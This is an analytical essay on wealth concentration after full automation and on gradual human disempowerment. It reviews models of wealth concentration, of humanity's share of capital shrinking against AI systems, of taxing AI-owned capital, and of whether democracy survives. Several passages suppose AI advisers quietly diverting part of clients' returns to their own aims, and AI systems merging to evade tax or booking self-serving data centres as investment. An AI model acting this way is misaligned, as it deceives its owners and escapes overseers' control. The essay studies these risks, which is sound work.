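where r is the return on wealth, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, γ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption, and S is capital's share of income after depreciation. The difference on the left is the return gap. It rises with automation because automation raises S.

The return gap determines how concentrated wealth becomes. Until a loss occurs, a household's wealth, counting the value of its future wages, grows at the rate (r − ρ)/γ, which equals p · S. The chance of going t years without a loss is e^(−pt). Putting these together, the fraction of households with more than x times the starting amount, among those with equal wages, is

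x^(−1/S)

If S is 0.2, about one household in 100,000 has more than ten times its starting wealth, compared with one in 100 if S is 0.5. The richest 1% hold 2.5% of wealth when S is 0.2, 10% when it is 0.5 and 40% when it is 0.8, and their share approaches 100% as S approaches 1.

The high values of S are well above those Moll and colleagues studied. They applied a fuller version of the model, with risky investments, to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980, and estimated that the return gap widened by 1.5 to 3.5 percentage points. Their measure of inequality among top incomes, which equals S in the simple version, rises from 0.54 to 0.65 in the fuller one, about three quarters of the historical increase. Wages in the lower and middle parts of the distribution fall, because owners take part of the benefit of automation as higher returns.

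The risk of loss, p, does not appear in the final formula. If trusts or longer lives made losses rarer, each fortune would last longer, but the return gap would shrink in proportion, so wealth would be no more concentrated for a given S. This result depends on extra capital pushing down the return. Under full automation the return might hardly fall, and rarer losses would then make wealth more concentrated, as Trammell and Patel expect.

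*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) reports a less extreme result. It simulates 2,000 people over 600 periods while machines take over up to about 95% of tasks. In the model, some people earn persistently higher returns than others, as studies of real households have found. Without taxes or redistribution, the Gini coefficient for wealth starts at about 0.6 and settles at about 0.63, and the richest 1% own 24% of wealth. That share depends heavily on how much returns differ between people. It is 24% when returns have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, 12% at 3 points, and 39% at 7 points.

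This is weak evidence against runaway inequality because the assumptions rule most of it out. In every period, 2% of the simulated people die, and newcomers with little wealth replace them. Wossnig also sets the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour at 0.6, so production always depends on workers. The sensitivity to returns is more informative because it suggests that even modest differences between the returns of rich and poor would matter a lot.

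### Heirs and poor countries

Young people now build wealth by saving from their wages, and older people's capital helps raise those wages. Without wages, a person's wealth would depend on how much their parents owned per child and how much of it they passed on. Education and talent would make almost no difference. If one generation spent the family fortune, its descendants could probably never rebuild it, so Trammell and Patel expect more families to set up trusts that prevent heirs from spending quickly. They expect charitable foundations to grow for similar reasons. US law requires foundations to spend 5% of their assets each year, which would hardly slow the growth of a foundation that earned 30%.

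Dividing fortunes among many children has often broken them up. Alexander considers whether this would happen again, perhaps on a huge scale if artificial wombs and robot nannies let rich people have thousands of children. He doubts it would matter much, because some of the rich would choose not to divide their wealth. High returns also weaken the effect. At 10% a year, a fortune grows more than seventeenfold in 30 years, so each of four children could inherit over four times what their parent started with.

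Alexander suggests that the largest wealth gaps might instead be between generations. People alive at the start of the AI boom could invest even a small income for centuries, and latecomers would never catch up.

The outlook for poor countries is similar. Over roughly the past 75 years they have on average grown faster than rich ones, because they could import machines and methods that made underused workers more productive. That advantage disappears when machines can run without workers. Trammell and Patel expect income per person to stay roughly in proportion to each country's initial capital per person, so a country that starts with a tenth of another's capital per person would have about a tenth of the other's income per person, however fast both grew. Natural resources would help some countries, but foreigners already own many of those resources, including about half of South Africa's.

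Countries that are rich today could fall behind too. Wossnig models a country like the United Kingdom that pays about an eighth of its output to foreign owners for the use of their AI. In the model, foreigners eventually own about 70% of the country's capital, or nearly all of it if the payments grow as automation advances.

Who gains from AI depends largely on whether its developers can keep the profits. Imas pointed out in the June interview that electricity mostly benefited the people who used it, and that AI could do the same if freely available models stay only a few months behind the best ones. A Nigerian firm could then use nearly the same AI as an American one. Trammell advised poor countries to start buying a share of the world economy now, while continuing to train their workers.

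### Whether unequal wealth would matter

Some critics accept that wealth would become extremely unequal but see little harm in it. Arguing against Piketty on Econlib (2014), the economist David Henderson wrote that what matters is inequality in consumption, which was probably as low as it had ever been in the United States. In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the economist Tom Holden raised a similar objection to Trammell and Patel's argument. On this view, a fortune that its owner never spends takes no food or housing from anyone, and reinvesting it makes the economy larger.

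Zvi goes further and thinks absolute consumption matters most. He would gladly accept a thousand times what he has now, with no ageing or death, even if other people owned galaxies. But he grants that people are often right to fear inequality, because enough wealth soon becomes power. This is a large concession, because an owner can reinvest every dollar and still decide what firms build and which politicians get funding. Control could therefore be unequal even if consumption were fairly equal.

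Others say a small amount of capital would be plenty. Alexander calculates in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* that if the economy grows a hundredfold, $25,000 in the stock market becomes $2.5 million. Trammell told Patel that if capital is productive enough to automate most work, returns should be high and most goods should be getting cheaper, so a little saving would buy a lot. The $2.5 million figure holds only if listed shares grow as fast as the economy, which they might not if private firms captured most of the growth. The owner must also be able to leave the money invested.

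Alexander relies on redistribution to provide for people without savings. If total wealth grew a hundredfold, 1% of it would equal everything people own today, and if it grew a millionfold, 0.0001% would. He notes that about 2% of US income already goes to charity and 25% passes through government programmes. In Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, he adds that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pledged to give away 10% of his wealth. He jokes that the worst case is owning a moon in one of Amodei's galaxies.

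Whether private giving would be enough depends on how much the economy grows. L Rudolf L calculated that American billionaires' wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold before giving 1% of it to people abroad would amount to $500,000 for each person on Earth. After hundredfold growth, the same 1% would come to only about $700 each, paid once. In that case, governments would have to do most of the redistribution. Alexander thinks it fairly likely that voters would tax fortunes heavily enough to shrink them, if democratic rules still applied.

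He also warns that the first people to lose their jobs could suffer badly before the economy has grown much. He treats oligarchy and the loss of human control as serious problems that more savings would not solve. His figures are therefore a good answer to the fear of permanent poverty, but they do not address L Rudolf L's concern about why anyone powerful would still care about other people.

### People who own little

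How someone with modest savings fares depends on when AI takes over their job, what they have invested in, and whether they can avoid spending the capital before it has grown. Shares in a broad range of companies look much safer than a house or a large stake in a single AI firm. Even with good investments, their share of total wealth would probably fall, because richer people can reinvest more of what they earn.

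Bayraktar (2026), in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets*, models households that differ in both skill and wealth. A low-skilled household with substantial capital is partly insulated from automation because it receives some of the profits from replacing labour. Automation lowers total consumption in a scenario with concentrated ownership and raises it in one with broader ownership. Bayraktar places the United States near the boundary between the two. The scenarios also differ in productivity, how exposed low-skilled workers are and how fast old equipment becomes obsolete, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from ownership.

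Small savers could also lose leverage that they rarely notice. Firms and governments now need their savings for investment. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (Edhan and Hellman, 2026) defines "breakaway" as the point at which savings from machine and AI income can pay for further automation without any help from workers.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 60 and save 10%, while owners receive 40 and save 40%. If automation requires 20 units of investment, owners can supply only 16, and the other 4 must come from workers. If automation then cuts workers' income to 45 and output stays at 100, owners receive 55 and save 22, enough to fund the investment alone. Breakaway can occur even if output falls. At an output of 96, owners would still receive 51 and save 20.4. Edhan and Hellman have not fitted their model to data, so it can't be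 used to estimate when this might happen. In their model, investors can also do best by starting to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still useful to them.

About a quarter of Americans have no wealth, or owe more than they own. High returns on capital would not help them, since they have nothing to invest. After full automation they would live on what governments or richer people chose to give them, and neither would need their work or their savings.

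## Ownership models: whether humans keep their share against AI systems

In the wealth models, people own all wealth, either directly or through firms. Millidge drops that assumption and expects humanity's share of wealth to shrink towards zero, even in a peaceful transition without confiscation. AI systems would acquire capital through ordinary trade because of what he calls value leakage, meaning that some of the gains from new activity always go to parties other than the existing owners.

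### How owners lose ground without losing property

Economic revolutions change the form of capital. Before the Industrial Revolution it was mostly farmland, and the aristocrats who owned the land did not end up owning most of the factories. After AGI the most profitable assets might be computing power, trained AI systems or things nobody has thought of yet. Someone who owns office buildings and oil fields would have to sell them, perhaps at a loss, and then judge unfamiliar assets. Newcomers start with less but avoid these difficulties. By itself, this is a reason to expect different people to be rich. It affects humanity as a whole only if some of the newcomers are AI systems that keep what they earn.

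Millidge doubts that investors who can't tell which new assets will succeed can buy a small part of everything instead. Index funds hold established companies, but in a revolution most growth comes from new firms. Large venture funds and start-up accelerators come closer, but ordinary savers can invest in them, if at all, only through a pension fund, with several layers of fees. Some of the best new firms also need so little outside money that their founders never sell much of the company.

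Suppose existing companies grow in value from $100 trillion to $300 trillion while new ones grow from nothing to $700 trillion. People who own all of the old companies and none of the new ones would own 30% of the total. If they had also financed the new companies in return for 60% of the shares, they would own 72%. The other 28% would belong to the founders, who might be AI systems.

Owners also have to charge the right price for what they own. Suppose a human cartel controls all the computing power and rents it to three AI-run firms. With one unit each, the firms could earn $100, $60 and $30. Supplying a unit costs the cartel $10, including an ordinary return on its capital. If the cartel must charge every firm the same price, its best choice is $60. Two firms buy, and the cartel makes $100 above its costs. The most productive firm keeps $40, and the least productive one stays idle, which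 wastes a possible gain of $20. Under perfect price discrimination, a cartel that knew what each firm could earn would charge them $100, $60 and $30, make $160 above its costs and leave them nothing.

Millidge argues that owners could not do this after AGI, because nobody can predict what a new kind of business will earn, and whoever runs it knows more about it than its suppliers do. The $40 then becomes capital that belongs to an AI system and earns its own return. Competition between human owners would push the rent down towards $10, leaving more for the AI system.

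Competition between AI firms, however, helps owners keep their share. If computing power is scarce and a hundred firms could all run the $100 business, they will bid close to $100 for it, even if the owner knows nothing about the business. AI systems are easy to copy, so owners may lose value mainly to firms with something rivals can't copy, such as private data or a large network of customers.

Even a small leak of new value to newcomers compounds. If 1% goes to them, they own capital in the next round and earn a return on it, while another 1% leaks from the original owners. Millidge concludes that the original owners would have to capture all new value to keep their position. He guesses that incumbents today capture less than half, and notes that faster growth fits more rounds into each decade. The logic is valid, but a 1% leak and a 50% leak have very different consequences, and he doesn't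 estimate which is closer to the truth for AI.

He adds that managers usually have more control over a firm than its shareholders do, so people could lose control well before they lose their shares. He proposes preventing the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs, and he sees little direct commercial reason to build such systems. One reader disagreed, arguing that an agent that can pursue a goal for years is worth more than one that can't. But an agent can be skilled at long projects without owning the proceeds, just as a pension fund manager plans decades ahead with other people's money.

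### Delegation in the economy, the state and culture

Kulveit and colleagues rely less on AI systems becoming legal owners, although they mention that some might effectively own themselves. They start from the two ways people now steer the economy, as buyers and as the workers who make most of its decisions. Without wages, people would have much less to spend. Firms would also let AI systems choose whom to hire, what to invest in and which suppliers to use, because a company that insisted on human review would be slower than its rivals.

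Several pressures speed this up. Employers must pay payroll taxes and follow wage and safety rules for human workers, but few similar taxes or rules apply to AI labour. Once people expect AI to take over an occupation, firms and students stop investing in the skills for that occupation, which makes the takeover more likely. The work may also become too fast, large and complex for anyone to supervise. Eventually, most economic activity might serve AI operations, for example by building computing infrastructure for purposes that mean nothing to humans. GDP and human incomes could still rise throughout this process.

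Kulveit and colleagues argue that voters may not be able to use the state to correct this, because the economy, the state and culture would all become less dependent on people, and losing influence over one would weaken people's hold on the others. If a government taxes AI companies and uses the proceeds to restore its citizens' economic position, it also gains economic leverage over them, because they rely on its support and it no longer depends on them.

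Until now, ruinous ideologies have tended to fail along with the communities that adopted them, which has been a crude safeguard for culture (here including beliefs, values, art and media). If AI systems produce and spread most ideas, an idea could flourish while the people who believe it do badly, even without any AI system plotting against them. Companies could also pay to promote ideas that suit them. The tobacco industry spent decades influencing legislation and public attitudes, and a much richer AI industry could do more.

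The tobacco example shows that money can sway politics and culture for a long time, but many governments did eventually restrict smoking over the industry's objections. Those governments still needed healthy workers and the taxes those workers paid, so the precedent is only somewhat reassuring.

### Why AI systems would own anything

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, the researcher Tom Davidson objects that the gradual disempowerment argument never explains why AI systems would own capital. A tractor that replaces a farmhand earns no wage, and its owner receives the income. If AI systems likewise earn nothing, all income becomes capital income and goes to human owners. Workers lose their wages, but humanity's share of income stays at 100%.

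Competition doesn't obviously change this. Davidson points out that he could compete by letting his AI systems make as much money for him as possible without any oversight, and the profits would still be his. Some people want AI systems to have property rights, as the debates around *AI Rights for Human Safety* and AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026) show, but a legislature would have to grant those rights. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes AI-run corporations, which would accumulate resources if they did well. A human who owned such a corporation would still have little reason to let an AI system spend the firm's assets on the system's own aims.

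Davidson then supposes that AI systems do earn wages. An AI lawyer that earned $5 an hour and paid $1 to rent computing power could save $4. But new copies are quick to start, so more AI lawyers would enter the market until lower fees or higher rents left them nothing to save. Malthus expected population growth to do the same to human wages. AI systems might then receive most of the wages in the economy and still own nothing, because they would pay everything they earned to the computers' owners.

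A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that the same reasoning would imply that monkeys have nothing to fear from humans, because humans will multiply until they can barely feed themselves. Davidson answered that no part of the human economy is set up to provide for monkeys, whereas people who held all the disposable income would still decide what an AI economy produced. The co-author also argued that companies would never have money left to grow under perfect competition, yet some earn more than their costs, reinvest the difference and gain lasting advantages from their size. Davidson conceded that AI wages probably wouldn't fall all the way to subsistence, but he expected them to come close.

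The comparison with companies is a good reason to expect humans to lose some of their share to AI systems, but it doesn't show that the loss would be large, since the most profitable AI-run companies could still have human shareholders.

Davidson thinks that if AI systems nevertheless earned far more than they cost to run, governments could easily tax the income at over 50% and give it to people. The co-author doubts that this would be easy, because AI systems could merge into one legal organisation in which consumption, trade, employment and investment all look alike. Davidson accepts that this would be a distinctive way to avoid tax, and that it could tilt the economy towards AI preferences even if AI systems earned no wages. For example, an AI-run firm might build a data centre for its own purposes and record the cost as an investment.

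Only a small fraction of humans own much capital, so Davidson's reasoning leads to an extreme concentration of economic power among a few people. He doesn't conclude that most people would be fine, but he rejects the inference that all humans would lose power. If researchers have solved alignment, meaning that AI reliably does what its users or developers want, he guesses that all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

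Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, list several ways AI systems could come to hold income. Managers might give them authority in order to win market share, or the law might recognise them as persons. AI systems might also work through human "puppets" or break the law. If they continued to respect human property, a human economy and an AI economy would exist side by side, each accumulating machines. Growiec and colleagues expect the human economy's share of the total to shrink toward zero. Inequality among humans might even decline, because the human economy would be fairly stagnant.

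In this forecast, the human economy falls behind because people run their machines themselves, using AI as a tool at most. Owners who could put equally capable AI in charge of their machines would not have this disadvantage, and Davidson's case assumes that they could.

### AI advisers that work for their owners

Good AI advisers would remove most of the disadvantages Millidge describes. An adviser as capable as any AI founder could spot new kinds of assets, invest in young firms and work out what a tenant can afford to pay. Davidson compares such advisers to venture capitalists, who already invest other people's money, and thinks the arrangement would fail only if the AI were badly misaligned.

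Kulveit replied that it is hard to buy into the whole economy during radical technological change, and that both property and taxation depend on the state, which people would have to rely on more than before. Davidson asked why they would rely on it more, given that property already depends entirely on the state. A co-author answered that people who lose their savings today can still work, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This answer is convincing for anyone who lives on capital. Expropriation may be no more likely than before, but it would do much more damage.

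The co-author also noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, even with good advice. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that the same rules would shut out most AI systems. Such barriers therefore favour insiders over outsiders. They hurt humanity as a whole only if the insiders are AI systems.

More fundamentally, Kulveit doubts that formal ownership would keep giving people control. British kings once had a large say in what taxes were collected and how they were spent. The tax authority is still called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the present king has practically no say in either. An investment account could likewise carry a person's name without giving them control over the money. Kulveit expects AI systems in large institutions to serve the institution rather than the person nominally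 in charge. Davidson doesn't see why the people in charge wouldn't notice this and change the AI's goals.

Davidson and Kulveit also disagree about whether wealth protects people's judgement. Davidson thinks people with most of the money would decide which films, ideas and companions AI systems produced. Kulveit objects that culture shapes what people want. He gives the example of anonymous accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan, that influence Elon Musk's opinions even though Musk is more than ten million times richer. Davidson replies that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, and that ideas which harm Musk have generally reduced his influence. The example shows that a rich person can be easy to persuade, but it is weaker evidence that persuasion would cost rich people their wealth.

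Even if developers know how to build loyal AI advisers, clients may choose disloyal ones that earn them more. For example, one adviser might earn 10% a year and pass all of it on, while another earns 12% but diverts one percentage point to its own aims. Every client does better with the disloyal adviser, at 11% instead of 10%. But about 8% of the growth then goes to AI systems, and a client who refuses falls behind those who accept. One of Kulveit's co-authors expects large trade-offs of this kind between safety and performance. He suggests that some people would knowingly accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting their AI do as it pleased afterwards.

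Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, likewise expects people to voluntarily hand over more and more power, even if each AI system is aligned with its user and its developer. Davidson tried to build the best case for this view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies, spread across several rival blocs, whose customers grew used to AI systems that gave them a tiny benefit and diverted more than 99% of the value. He found this scenario more convincing than he had expected but still unlikely, because people would have years to notice the problem and strong reasons to cooperate.

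### How fast the human share would shrink

Simple arithmetic shows how much depends on the size of the leak. The numbers here are illustrations, not forecasts. Let the total stock of capital double in each round, with human-owned and AI-owned capital growing at the same rate. A fraction l of the growth on human capital leaks to AI systems, which reinvest it. People who start a round with a share h of all capital finish it with h + (1 − l)·h, out of a new total of 2. Their new share is

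h · (1 − l/2)

Restrepo's figures for computing power suggest how many rounds there could be. Growth from 10^21 operations per second to the possible long-run figure of 10^54 would take about 110 doublings. If people start out owning everything, they keep the following shares.

| Leak per doubling | Human share after 10 doublings | Human share after 110 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 58% |
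| 10% | 60% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 6% | practically zero |

Millidge is right that any constant leak eventually reduces the human share to zero. But with a 1% leak, people would still own more than half of everything after the economy had grown by a factor of 10^33. With a 10% leak, they would lose half within 14 doublings of the economy. Ten doublings is already thousandfold growth, so the middle column is probably more relevant to anyone alive today.

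People's own spending could have the same effect as a leak. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of capital and reinvest everything, while people consume half of the growth in their own capital. By the time the AI systems' capital has doubled 16 times, they own as much as all of humanity, even if nothing more has leaked to them. Trammell and Patel's argument that the most patient savers end up owning nearly everything would apply to AI systems too, if the law let them own anything.

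### Taxing AI-owned capital

A tax can stop the decline. Let a government take a fraction t of the growth on AI-owned capital and give it to people, who keep it invested. In each round people lose an amount l·h and gain t·(1 − h). Their share settles where the two are equal, at

h = t/(t + l)

With a leak of 10%, a 1% tax leaves people with about 9% of all capital, a 10% tax leaves them with half, and a 50% tax leaves them with 83%. Davidson thinks governments could easily tax at more than 50%. With a leak of 1%, a 1% tax is enough for people to keep half. These shares last indefinitely, whereas without the tax even the smallest leak would eventually leave people with nothing.

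The formula assumes that people reinvest the money. Korinek and Lockwood model the opposite case, in which an AI entity owns all the capital and people consume whatever the government collects from it. The entity spends some of its resources on its own goals and reinvests the rest. A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to tax later. In the basic version of the model, the best yearly rate for people is

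τ = 1 − β

where β measures how much they value consumption next year compared with this year. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4% of the resources that remain after the AI entity's own spending. It doesn't depend on how productive the AI is or what it wants.

The tax rate rises to about 11% if people are less willing to wait for future gains and capital would grow by 20% a year without the tax. At 11%, people's first payment equals about 13% of the capital stock, which then grows by 7% a year. At 4%, their first payment would equal about 5% of the stock, but the stock would grow by 15% a year, and after about 14 years their income would be higher than at the 11% rate.

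People in this model grow steadily richer without owning anything, but they have no control over the capital. Their income depends entirely on a government that wants only what is best for them and an AI entity that pays what it owes. It is hard to say why either would keep doing so. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that governments must pass taxes on AI use early, before they lose their incentive to look after their citizens.

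In *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens*, Kulveit criticizes economists for letting the numbers in their models change after AGI while assuming that the basic structure of society stays the same. The formula t/(t + l) is open to the same criticism because it treats the tax as fixed while ownership shifts. If wealth buys political influence, the tax should fall as the human share falls.

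Suppose then that the tax rate is 20% multiplied by the human share, so that people who own half of all capital can obtain a tax of 10%. With a leak of 10%, the human share settles at 50%, compared with 67% under a fixed tax of 20%. If the starting rate is only 8%, a fixed tax would preserve a share of 44%, but under a tax that weakens with the human share, that share falls toward zero because the tax always returns less than the leak removes. People would hold about 9% after 110 doublings, and their share would still be falling.

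This is a small version of the feedback between economy and state that Kulveit and colleagues describe, with a threshold added. The tax can survive some loss of political influence if it starts out stronger than the leak, but it eventually fails if it starts out weaker. Davidson's first two points are reasons to expect a small leak, and his third is a reason to expect a high tax. The disagreement is therefore about how large the leak is and who sets the tax. Nobody has measured the leak, and the growth models can't be used to determine who would set the tax.

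### Whether losing relative share would be bad

Some people accept that humanity's share will shrink and don't mind. In a January 2025 comment on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett asked whether a gradual, peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. Growth often reduces a group's relative power without making its members worse off, as it did with the aristocracy. Barnett argues that sophisticated AI agents may deserve a say over the future, as human children do, and that individual people could gain a great deal by trading with them or even joining them. If so, only someone with a strong loyalty to the human species would regard the smaller share as a loss in itself.

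The arithmetic partly supports him. With a leak of 10%, humanity's share falls to 0.4% over 110 doublings, but its wealth still grows more than 10^30-fold. Millidge, who is much more worried about the outcome, also thinks people would probably live far better than they do now while their share approached zero.

That wealth might not buy everything people need, because some things, such as land, don't become more plentiful. If people could afford only 0.4% of the Earth's land, each of eight billion people would have about 75 square metres, compared with nearly 19,000 now. AI systems might not bid much for land on Earth, and people might choose to spend more of their wealth on it. But Barnett's case that individuals would gain depends on such details, and even if average wealth is high, AI systems could still price people out of basic resources, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

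One critic asked whether Barnett was simply proposing that people surrender in advance to whoever takes over. Critics granted that a takeover would be desirable by definition if people changed their values to favour the new owners, but asked why people shouldn't then change their values to be happy with anything. Another reply was that the new owners would surely count themselves among those who matter, but might not count humans. People who still held a large share of capital, or whose work the AI systems needed, could bargain for their interests to count. People with 0.4% of capital and no useful labour would have to hope that the AI systems cared about them or kept to rules made when humans were stronger.

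## Political theory: whether property rights survive when labour is not needed

A property right is a claim that other people have to enforce. Someone who owns shares in a data centre company relies on a registrar to record them, on managers to pay the dividend, on a court to rule against managers who keep it, and on officials to carry out the ruling. People do nearly all of this work today, and many of them own property that they want the courts to protect. After full automation, machines could do this work, and whoever controlled them might gain nothing by protecting the savings of people whose labour nobody needs.

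### Why elites accepted democracy

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson explain the spread of democracy by how much elites stood to lose from it. The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel summarises their theory in *Is Democracy a Fad* (2021) and applies it to automation. In a farming society, the elite's wealth is mostly land, which a new government can divide among peasants without losing much output, so landowners have a lot to fear from voters. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owners can threaten to build the next one abroad. Factory owners also benefit from some of what voters want, such as schools, because they need educated workers.

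Industrial elites also pay more for refusing. Workers who live in cities can gather in crowds, conscripts can demand the vote in return for fighting, and unrest does more damage when supply chains are long. Garfinkel's argument about automation can be set out like this:

- Elites accept democracy when refusing would cost them more than accepting.
- Refusing has been expensive because ordinary people could strike, resist conscription and revolt.
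- Accepting has been fairly cheap because voters in industrial societies made moderate demands, some of which helped elites too.
- Full automation makes strikes and conscription irrelevant, lets machines put down revolts, and leaves many voters dependent on welfare payments.
- Elites would therefore have little reason to accept democracy after full automation.

Suppose democracy would cost an elite 20 units of income in taxes, while resisting it would cost 35 (10 for soldiers and police, and 25 in output lost to strikes and unrest). The elite accepts democracy. If machines reduce the cost of resisting to 5 while the taxes voters would demand rise to 50, the elite resists.

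The argument depends mostly on the claim that machines can put down revolts. Landowners needed peasants for thousands of years and hardly ever gave them a vote, so being needed for production has not been enough to win political power. If people without useful work could still make a country ungovernable, elites would still have to bargain with them. Boix, in *AI and democracy*, likewise expects AI to strengthen states' ability to monitor and repress people, on top of its economic effects.

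Weapons have changed the balance of power between rulers and ruled before. Drago and Laine write that bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of charioteers could have good weapons. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and both power and wealth became less concentrated. Whether AI weapons concentrate or spread power depends on whether ordinary people can get them and whether the people who build them keep control. A drone fleet that needs a billion-dollar data centre would concentrate power more than drones that anyone can buy.

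The theory is better at explaining why elites gave up power than at predicting whether they could take it back. To take power back in an established democracy, someone would have to cancel elections or make them meaningless, either while many officials and soldiers were still human or after voters had let machines replace them. Garfinkel himself warns against trusting such theories too much, because they are hard to confirm and leave out culture.

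Garfinkel also has a simpler reason for pessimism. Democracy was very rare for about five thousand years and then became common over about two hundred, and trends that short often reverse. European witch-hunting rose and collapsed within a similar period, though Christianity and Islam have remained widespread for far longer. One reader quoted Garfinkel as giving a 4-in-5 chance that far fewer people would live in democracies a thousand years from now, and suggested staying closer to even odds until somebody had counted how often such trends last. That seems reasonable, since a handful of examples can't establish a rate.

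### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine start from revenue rather than from revolt. A government that depends on taxing its citizens' work has a reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts. A company that competes for skilled staff has a reason to pay them well. They argue that AI will remove these reasons, much as oil can, and they call the result the intelligence curse. Their reasoning has four steps:

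- Powerful organisations look after people because people bring in money or affect who holds power.
- AI will bring in money without people.
- AI will also help those in power to detect and defeat threats.
- Powerful organisations will therefore stop investing in people.

The claim about threats matters more than the change in revenue, though revenue gets most of the attention. If elections still decide who governs, politicians have a reason to look after voters even if voters pay no tax. Drago and Laine largely accept this. They note that oil did not do the usual harm in some countries that were already well-run democracies when they found it, and they think democracy is probably necessary for breaking the intelligence curse. They expect autocracies to succumb to the curse because better surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would make an uprising hopeless, and because a regime that makes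 concessions under threat can withdraw them later.

The argument for democracies relies more on competition between states. A country can't adopt just any social system, because rivals may outgrow or conquer it. Over the past two centuries, the most competitive countries have mostly been those with educated and fairly free populations, but a new technology could break that link. Suppose two countries start with economies of equal size. One reinvests all its income from AI and grows by 10% a year, while the other pays part of it to citizens and grows by 8%. After 50 years, the first country's economy is 2.5 times as large as the second's. Whether this endangers the second country depends on how much cheaper it is to defend a country than to attack it. A rich country that can deter invasion could accept slower growth and keep paying its citizens, though competition would still limit how much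 it paid.

The intelligence curse is a theory about neglecting people, which is different from seizing their property. Drago and Laine answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers by pointing out that the state would have no incentive to fund the schools. This reasoning applies less well to commercial courts, because Drago and Laine expect companies and states to keep trading land, energy, computing power and robots with each other, and that trade needs some way to enforce contracts. A small investor who owns the same kind of shares as a large fund could benefit from courts that exist for the fund's sake. A person who relies on a public pension has no such protection, because no powerful organisation holds the same claim.

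### The power to destroy

Trammell and Patel deny that people must stay useful to keep a democracy. They think people could draw power from being able to cause destruction instead of from being needed for production. They imagine a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. This would be a crime today, but they call that a political question rather than a technological one. They hope for a much milder form of power, enough for people to demand a say in how laws are written but not enough to cripple the world. They compare finding this new source of power to going to the gym once jobs stopped keeping people fit.

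The virus example shows how hard this would be to arrange. Paying ten million blackmailers $100,000 a year each would cost $1 trillion a year, and every payment would encourage more threats. If 100 million people could each release a virus, and one in a million did so in a given year, there would be 100 releases. A workable version would have to let people cause disruption only when many of them agree, and without killing anyone, as strikes do now. One such proposal is to give citizens switches that stop machines.

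A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied to Trammell and Patel that biological weapons mostly endanger humans, so they threaten a state less as more of it runs on machines. If people could still threaten the state this way, a large population living freely would be a serious danger to it, and the state would have a reason to make that population smaller or easier to control. The co-author also doubts that voters could fall back on other safeguards. Human control of the state rests on elections, human officials, human soldiers and the possibility of revolt, and the state's dependence on people may fall in all these areas at about the same time.

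Guive Assadi, who works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories, is more hopeful about weak groups. He told the podcast AXRP that insurgents often force a much stronger enemy to take heavy losses to win. The host, Daniel Filan, added that the more valuable the machines are, the more there is to destroy, although AI systems might be much better at guarding them. The objection about viruses doesn't apply to sabotage of power lines or data centres, so people could keep some bargaining power for a while by threatening it. But that power would last only as long as attacking such sites stayed easier than defending them, and the defenders would have the better technology.

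### Taxes that people enforce on each other

Transfers can also survive without threats from their recipients. Patel notes that about 20% of a six-figure US income goes to old people, although few earners would give that much to a 70-year-old stranger. Earners pay because becoming an outlaw or moving abroad would be worse. He hopes AI systems and the firms that use them will support humans in the same way. This would work only at moderate tax rates, since a taxpayer facing a 99% rate might well leave.

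The mechanism is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to change their behaviour. Suppose a taxpayer owes $20,000 and would lose $50,000 if caught evading. If the other taxpayers keep funding the tax authority and the chance of being caught is 60%, evading costs $30,000 on average, so paying is cheaper. The recipients don't have to threaten anyone. This deters individual evaders, but if most taxpayers agreed to abolish the tax, nobody would be left to punish them.

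A critic of Patel's essay argued roughly that AI systems wouldn't have to break the law or leave the country, because they could go to court or campaign to change the rules. The critic also said that groups which lost all their economic power have seldom, if ever, kept their political power. Today's pensioners are a weaker counterexample if much of their support comes from workers who expect to grow old themselves, because AI systems don't expect to become human.

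*Capital in the 22nd Century* contains a more optimistic argument about democracies. Governments now limit taxes on high incomes partly because they want people to work hard and start companies. That reason disappears once machines do the work. Voters also tend to see inherited fortunes as less deserved than earnings, so a government could tax those fortunes heavily without seeming to threaten personal rights in general. The argument assumes that democracy lasts, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge.

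Garfinkel uses almost the same facts to reach the opposite conclusion. If wealth has nothing to do with merit and is easy to redistribute, voters will demand more redistribution, so the rich have more to fear from democracy. Automation could have both effects, making redistribution easier for a government that voters control while giving the rich a stronger motive to take that control away. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that the AI industry's need for computing has already concentrated capital and strengthened the industry's interest in regulatory capture, or getting regulators to serve the companies they regulate.

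Capital can also move abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the investor then reinvests all returns in the other country, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first once the total has grown by half. This takes about eight years at a return of 5%, but only about seven months at 100%. Trammell and Patel add that a tax haven today stays small because it has few workers, so larger countries can put pressure on it cheaply. The United States, for example, got Switzerland to give up bank secrecy by threatening foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America. But a haven that used robots instead of workers could outgrow the countries that wanted to punish it.

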